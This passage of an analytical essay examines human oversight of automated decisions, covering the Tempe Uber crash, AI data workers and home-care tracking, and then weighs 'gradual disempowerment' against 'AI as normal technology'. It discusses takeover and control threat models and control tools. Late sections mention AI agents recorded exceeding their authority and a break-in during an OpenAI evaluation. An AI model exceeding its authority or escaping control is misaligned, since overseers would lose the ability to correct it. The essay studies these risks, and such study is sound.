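Formal rights removed few of these obstacles. The GDPR's right to contest covers solely automated decisions, so it did not apply in the Dutch case, where staff took part in every decision. In Australia, people could go to a tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia notes that many tribunal decisions struck down income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept applying the rule to everyone else. Requiring the agency to prove a debt before collecting it would have helped more people, including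 those who never opened the letter.

### The operator in Tempe

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest person. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish writes that people can end up in this role "accidentally or intentionally".

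The best-known test of the idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car driving itself at night killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, found that Vasquez was looking at her phone. She could have braked or steered at any time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision.

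Uber had made her inattention both more likely and more dangerous. It used to put two people in each test car but had switched to one a few months earlier. It had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid needless emergency stops. It relied on the operator to act during that second, when the car gave her no warning. Managers could check on operators through recorded video but rarely did.

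The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak supervision of testing among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and only Vasquez was prosecuted. She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

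Vasquez is a poor example of a moral crumple zone if the term requires that the person had almost no control, because watching the road was her job and would probably have saved Herzberg's life. The idea fits her case better if it means that blame was out of proportion to control. Several people made choices that contributed to the death, but only Vasquez, who had the least say over the car's design and staffing, got a criminal record. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in the front of each car, so the company evidently regarded staffing as part of the problem.

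Senior people are sometimes blamed too. The Dutch affair led a government to resign, and the Robodebt inquiry criticised ministers and senior officials. The type of proceeding may partly explain who gets blamed. A criminal trial is about what one defendant did, whereas a public inquiry can cover who designed the scheme and who ignored the warnings.

Some companies are now creating jobs in which workers could be blamed for an AI's errors, as Vasquez was. Amazon has reportedly required more-senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times. This is sensible if the senior engineers have time to read the changes, but if AI produces more code than they can read, their sign-off will mainly determine who gets blamed for errors.

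### Supplying judgement without authority

AI developers rely on large numbers of people to make judgements that the software cannot yet make. Data labellers mark what an image or a passage of text contains. Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and their decisions can also serve as training data. Raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like those the raters prefer.

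Chen and Metcalf describe how OpenAI reduced users' exposure to toxic language from GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The company needed examples of such language to train a filter, so it hired Sama, an outsourcing firm whose poorly paid workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and racist hate speech. Some of the material was illegal under American law. TIME reported in 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour.

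Raters in rich countries earn much more, but their jobs can be nearly as insecure. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contract workers who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs without warning. Some earned $28 to $32 an hour, while others earned $18 to $22 for the same work because a different contracting company had hired them. Two workers complained to the federal labour board that they had been fired unfairly, one of them after bringing up pay. Google replied that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic, the outsourcing company, or of its subcontractors.

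That reply reflects a recurring legal problem. The company that benefits from the work often does not employ the worker. Facebook moderators in Kenya sued Meta as well as its contractors, and Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. In April 2025, lawyers were preparing similar claims for moderators in Ghana. Moderators had spent years establishing whom they could sue before any court had ruled on the harm.

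None of these workers controls the system that depends on their judgement. A rater can mark an answer as dangerous, but she cannot change the guidelines that define "dangerous", find out what the developer did with her rating, or delay a release. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' terms, she supplies information to people who have institutional control but has none herself. Chen and Metcalf add that many data workers come from precarious groups, including prisoners and refugees, and typically have no voice on working conditions or ethical questions. The Alphabet Workers Union has tried to organise contractors together with Google's salaried staff, which could give contractors the support of colleagues who would be harder to replace.

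An employer can reply that people take these jobs because the alternatives are worse. This may often be true, and banning the work would then hurt the workers. That is a reason to let the jobs exist, but it doesn't justify giving the person who reads thousands of the model's answers no way to get a recurring fault fixed.

### The cost of monitoring home care

Electronic visit verification, the tracking app that US law requires for home health aides paid through Medicaid, creates a different kind of work for people with little power. The law called for a "minimally burdensome" system, but according to Chen and Metcalf, the federal government gave little guidance on what this meant, and states responded with intrusive policies and design choices. Developers also seem to have built the app for centrally managed care, although in many programmes the person receiving care directs the aide.

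Suppose a client feels unwell and asks her aide to collect a prescription instead of cooking lunch. The aide does what a good carer would do, but the app records that she left the house and did not do a planned task. She has to explain herself, and a mistake in the record could look like fraud. The agency gains a record of her visit, and the lawmakers can say they have acted against waste. The aide does the logging, loses privacy and risks a false accusation. Most people in this workforce are women of colour on low wages, who have the most to fear from such an accusation and the least money to defend themselves.

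Chen and Metcalf think policymakers should have studied how aides worked, asked clients what they needed, and considered whether a surveillance app was appropriate at all. A government may still need to check whether a visit took place, but a telephone call from the client's home might have done this without tracking the aide for the rest of the day.

### Do unequal burdens make errors last longer?

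These cases suggest that inequality is a problem for oversight as well as fairness. The people who suffer from a fault are often the first to notice it. If they are poor or easily replaced, they have little power to get anyone to act on what they know, so the fault lasts longer.

A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a fault causes 200 wrong decisions a month, and the benefits office investigates only after 50 people object. If a quarter of the people affected object, the office investigates after one month. If 5 per cent object, it takes five months. If 1 per cent object, it takes 25 months, by which time 5,000 people have received a wrong decision.

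| Case | Who knew early | Their power | Support for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Claimants, tribunal members | Could cancel one debt at a time | Strong |
| Dutch model | Parents saw the cuts but not the selection | Few objected | Partial |
| Home care app | Aides | Little say in the design | Consistent, but nobody has measured the delay |
| English school grades, 2020 | Students and their families | Public protest | Supports it by contrast |
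| Tempe crash | Uber's managers | Could change the car and the staffing | None |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's engineers | Could stop the evaluation | Counts against it |

Robodebt supports the argument best. Claimants knew when they had been paid, and anyone could check the simple arithmetic, yet the scheme continued for almost three years after the public criticism of 2016. The government abandoned averaging in November 2019, days before it conceded a Federal Court case that a legal aid service had brought for one claimant. That case seems to have achieved what hundreds of thousands of claimants without good lawyers could not, although the years of criticism presumably helped. The information was public throughout, so the obstacle was that officials did not have to respond to it.

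The government dropped England's algorithm for school grades within days. It affected students across the country at once, including some whose parents knew journalists and members of parliament. Students could easily see the fault by comparing their grade with their teacher's prediction. Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, and many recipients assumed the mistake was their own. Wealth alone therefore doesn't explain why the grading algorithm was dropped sooner than Robodebt.

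The Dutch case shows that victims do not always notice errors first. A parent could tell that officials had treated her harshly, but she could not tell from her own letter that the model selected foreigners more often. Discovering that required data on many applicants, which the agency held. Giving parents more power to complain would not have been enough unless someone could also examine the model.

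The last two rows of the table show that faults also persist when powerful people know about them. Uber's managers knew they had removed the second operator. OpenAI's engineers saw an alert and had the authority to act on it, but they misjudged its importance. Giving the people who bear the errors a say would correct some faults sooner, particularly in public services, but it would not fix bad judgement by those in charge.

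### Human decisions can be unequal too

Defenders of algorithms can object that people discriminated long before they used computers. The Dutch study partly supports this objection, because applicants whom the agency chose without the model received even fewer reminders. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also supports it, because advice from the fair model removed the professionals' bias against men.

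Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) make a stronger case in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used New York City bail records to simulate what would have happened if judges had released defendants in the order an algorithm recommended. The algorithm could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The poor and the innocent would have gained most, since they suffer when a judge wrongly detains someone who cannot pay. However, the simulated judges followed the algorithm, which real judges often do not.

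An algorithm is also easier to test than a caseworker, at least in principle. An auditor can change the nationality on an application and see whether the score changes, but she can't ask an official to forget the first version and decide again. This advantage depends on the agency's records. When Dutch officials examined their model, they could not reconstruct why it had selected particular applicants.

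The objection shows that removing the algorithm would not necessarily make decisions fair. It is a weaker defence of Robodebt, because automation let the department apply one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people. A caseworker with the same wrong idea could have raised only a few debts a day, and a colleague might have corrected her. A model that selects people more equally will still select some by mistake, and those people need a way to get the decision reversed and money for lawyers.

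## Can people lose control without AI seizing it?

Hollywood studios accepted limits on AI because they could not make films without writers, and the British government withdrew its grading algorithm partly, no doubt, because the angry families could vote. In both cases, people had influence because those in charge needed something from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI can supply what people now provide, people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system rebels or seizes anything. They call this loss of influence, as institutions come to need people less, gradual disempowerment.

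The best-known opposing view comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt.

### The argument in five steps

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which together form roughly this argument:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
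2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because nothing runs without human work and thought.
3. AI can do more and more of this work and thinking, and competition rewards organisations that let it.
4. As organisations need people less, strikes, boycotts and votes lose force too, and AI pursues any harmful incentives more effectively than people did.
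5. Losses of influence in one area cause losses in others, until people can no longer recover.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions. A property company's software could set rents exactly as its managers wish, and its obedience would not help the tenants.

The second step is the most original and the hardest to test. Even past governments that committed genocide needed people to farm, fight and keep records, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Nobody has seen a society that does not need people, so nobody knows how much being needed protects them.

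The fifth step is the strongest claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI does not prove either. A city that relies on AI to run its waterworks has not lost control if its engineers could take over within a week.

### The economy, culture and the state

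| | Why people matter now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and spend the wages | Firms use AI workers, so people have less to spend |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them | AI systems write, select and pass on ideas |
| State | They pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army | AI firms pay the taxes, and AI does much of the administration and policing |

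In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could reduce both shares. A firm can copy a trained AI system, run it all night and pay it no minimum wage. Expectations could speed up the change. If students believe AI will soon do all translation, fewer will train as translators, and publishers will then need the AI more.

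Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps more comfortable than today, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with their community, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could sustain a belief without people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could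 then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading, so the example shows how such a loop could begin but not that AI can sustain one.

Within the state, the most worrying change may be the automation of the police and the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even totalitarian rulers have needed people willing to carry out their orders. An automated force would remove this check, and better surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it grew.

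Changes in one area can spread because money, laws and ideas affect each other. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes, and AI firms with much larger profits could do the same. Attempts to protect people can also backfire. A government that restricts manipulative AI content, for example, gains more power over what citizens read.

People's influence may start to shrink before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans on these teams defer to the AI and the teams still outperform people working alone, more and more work will reflect human values poorly. For example, a newspaper could keep all its editors and still publish mostly what an AI assistant suggested.

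### A state that lives off AI firms

Taxes show most clearly how a government's incentives could change. Suppose a country of 10 million adults taxes all income at 30 per cent. Over several decades, AI firms grow and wages fall. The amounts are in billions.

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Wages | 600 | 450 | 250 |
| AI firms' profits | 50 | 600 | 1,750 |
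| Other income | 350 | 450 | 500 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of revenue from AI firms | 5% | 40% | 70% |

By the end, the average adult earns 25,000 a year instead of 60,000, so the government pays every adult 40,000. These payments cost 400 billion and leave 350 billion for everything else, more than the whole budget at the start. After tax, the average adult has 57,500 a year, up from 42,000.

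People are richer, but about 70 per cent of their income is now a payment that the government could cut. They also have less to bargain with. A month-long general strike would have cost the government 5 per cent of its annual revenue in lost tax on wages at the start, but would cost less than 1 per cent at the end. If the AI firms moved a month's profits abroad, the government would have lost 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue at the start but would lose 5.8 per cent at the end, which gives the firms slightly more bargaining power than the workers once had.

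The government also has less reason to invest in people. At first, a training scheme that cost 1 billion and raised wages by 5 billion a year would bring in 1.5 billion in annual tax, so it would pay for itself within a year. Once AI does most skilled work, the same scheme might raise wages by only 1 billion and bring in 0.3 billion. The finance minister would probably get a better return from a power station for data centres. She could choose the power station without wishing anyone harm and without being misled by the AI system that did her calculations.

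Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". The payments solve an economic problem, but they make people depend more on the state just as the state depends less on them.

However, the change in taxes does not by itself disempower anyone, because all 10 million adults can still vote. Pensioners in many democracies earn no wages and cannot strike, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. For people to lose control, elections would also have to stop working. This could happen, for example, if voters could no longer understand what the government's AI systems did, or if rulers no longer needed human officials and police to stay in power.

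### What oil states can and cannot show

Oil-rich countries are the closest real cases. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government relies mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues, citing a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, say that people who pay no tax participate less in politics, while the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. They use this as an illustration and do not test it.

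Other researchers have tested this idea, with mixed results. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule across 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, and not only in the Middle East. But oil might not be the cause, since countries with oil may differ in other ways that favour dictators. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over much longer periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In 2011 they reported that this had not happened, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

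Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments had nationalised foreign oil companies and were keeping far more of the income. If they are right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI firms would be more like the oil states after nationalisation than one that had to negotiate with private owners.

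Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Oil seems more likely to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. This is reassuring for countries with strong courts and elections, but less so for people already living under authoritarian governments. However, AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because oil money pays for soldiers and officials, whereas AI might replace them.

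*Position* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are fairly high but citizens have little say in government, a situation similar to relative disempowerment. Acting early is sensible because people can demand more while the government still needs them. But a tax on AI would also make the government more dependent on AI, so citizens should probably ask for legal guarantees as well as money.

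### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

"Normal" does not mean minor, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restates the thesis, which rests on four premises:

- AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it.
- Deployment is slow. Companies have to turn models into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change.
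- Many limits on AI's power lie outside the software, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.
- People can control AI without first making sure that it has the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many tools for controlling AI, including audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, which automatically halt a system when something goes wrong. Another is least privilege, which means giving a system access only to what its task requires.

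These tools address the fear that an AI will escape or disobey. They do little to answer the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because a closely monitored system that never exceeds its permissions can still replace a taxpayer or a soldier. The premise about speed is the one that bears on gradual disempowerment. If change takes decades, voters and legislators have many chances to redirect it while they still have influence.

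AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Most software that predicts people's behaviour for important decisions, such as criminal sentencing, still uses decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason for the slow adoption. A well-known sepsis tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

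The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that these examples come from the most cautious organisations, whereas the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may buy sepsis software slowly, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another study found that use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The two sides partly measure different things, since a doctor who asks one question a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours of use. The AI Futures Project also doubts that hours are the right measure, because a single conversation could determine a government's tariff policy.

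### What 2025 and 2026 have shown

Recent figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between using AI and benefiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Something other than writing code evidently limits how much software reaches the public.

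However, adoption is fairly fast. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI in under five years, though many might use it only lightly. AI companies have moved much faster. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) claims that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The figure is self-reported, but it fits the AI Futures Project's prediction that AI developers would be among the most important early adopters.

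The evidence on jobs partly supports each side. In notes on an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor cites the continuing demand for radiologists as a sign that AI often assists workers without replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) likewise report no widespread displacement, but they find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. Firms may be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, in which case the change would not show in the overall figures for some years.

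Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests, so the result does not refute the prediction, but it makes it more plausible that AI could influence culture without force.

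The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against the guide's claim that AI control does not seem "particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had neglected ordinary security, as the UN's scientific panel also suggested. That reply would support the claim that the tools exist, but it would not support the hope that companies will use them in time.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the label "normal" because a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. If he meant that, he and Kulveit may expect companies to be run in rather similar ways and disagree mainly about whether people would still be in charge of them.

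In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they used "normal" to reject the idea of AI as an exceptional, superintelligent force, and that AI's impacts will be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They say that much of the AI Futures Project's criticism does not address their argument, because the Project treats self-improving AI as the central question and they do not. They also decline to predict what happens after the period they describe. Gradual disempowerment might happen then, so both accounts could be right about different decades.

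### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public almost as onlookers. He thinks people who lose work or autonomy will organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects the EU, China and the United States to take different paths because their laws and welfare systems differ.

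Jedlička is right that a smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely, but his examples are less encouraging. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers did better, but a strike like theirs would achieve little if employers no longer needed the strikers' work. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, which is a reason to expect a struggle but not to expect people to win it.

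*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson, raises a different objection. Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, their owners receive the profits, and if AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. Most people might lose their influence, but a few owners and officials would gain it. Davidson cannot see why the heads of a few governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power too, especially if honest AI advisers warned them.

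Members of Kulveit's team have answered that legal ownership is not the same as control. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI system that serves a ministry may put the ministry's interests above those of whoever runs it. They add that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, and that leaders may knowingly trade long-term control for wealth and power now.

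The example of the king shows that formal authority can become empty, but not that it can do so unnoticed. English kings fought to keep their power and lost much of it through civil war and revolution. Davidson therefore seems right that the present argument better explains how most people could lose influence than how everyone could. That difference may not matter much to most people. In the invented country, someone who lives on a government payment has little control, whether the decisions come from ten shareholders or from software that no shareholder understands.

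### Is a disobedient AI the greater danger?

Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite AI systems doing what people intend is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend). He also thinks a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and can use AI to help solve it, whereas a takeover might leave no time to respond.

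Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the argument more seriously and knows of no good solution, but he too thinks misaligned AI could cause disaster earlier, faster and more dramatically. The AI Futures Project's timetable would also make takeover the more urgent problem. In 2025 it expected AI to enter a cycle of rapid self-improvement within two to ten years, probably long before most governments could come to depend on AI firms for revenue.

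The evidence so far supports this order of urgency. Developers have already recorded AI agents exceeding their authority, but nobody has measured a government becoming less responsive because it relies on AI. Still, Davidson's notes underestimate the danger of waiting. In the invented country, wages provide 30 per cent of revenue midway through the change and only 10 per cent at the end, so by the time the harm is obvious, the people who want to stop it have less to bargain with.

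### What would count for each side

The two accounts disagree about three matters of fact, and each could turn out to be right about some and wrong about others.

| Question | Would support gradual disempowerment | Would support normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will organisations adopt AI? | Firms that keep people in charge of decisions soon lose to firms that do not | AI use grows, but people still make most important decisions |
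| Will the economy still need human labour? | Labour's share of income falls far below 60 per cent and stays there | The share holds steady as people move into new work |
| Are institutions strong enough? | Governments that rely on AI revenue weaken elections, courts or the right to protest | Such governments still reverse unpopular uses of AI when voters object |

Early results could mislead in both directions. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a decade of good wages would not refute their argument. Nor would slow adoption, since the argument requires only that the change continues. Their theory is hard to test because it fits both rising and falling wages, and it would be more useful if they said how long wages could rise before they changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem,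 because they can always treat a fast change in one industry as an exception.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how complex laws become. Corporate decisions would be the hardest to count, because a manager who approves whatever the software recommends would appear in the records as the person who decided. It would help to plant wrong recommendations and measure how often managers reject them, much as employers test airport screeners with fake weapons.

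Institutional strength is the most important question and may be the easiest to study, because many governments publish their sources of revenue. Jedlička's argument suggests that countries will come to rely on AI taxes at different times. If they do, researchers could compare what happens to elections and civil rights in each country, much as they did with oil. Most of the evidence would come from the first countries to make the change, so their citizens would have to decide what guarantees to demand before that evidence was available.
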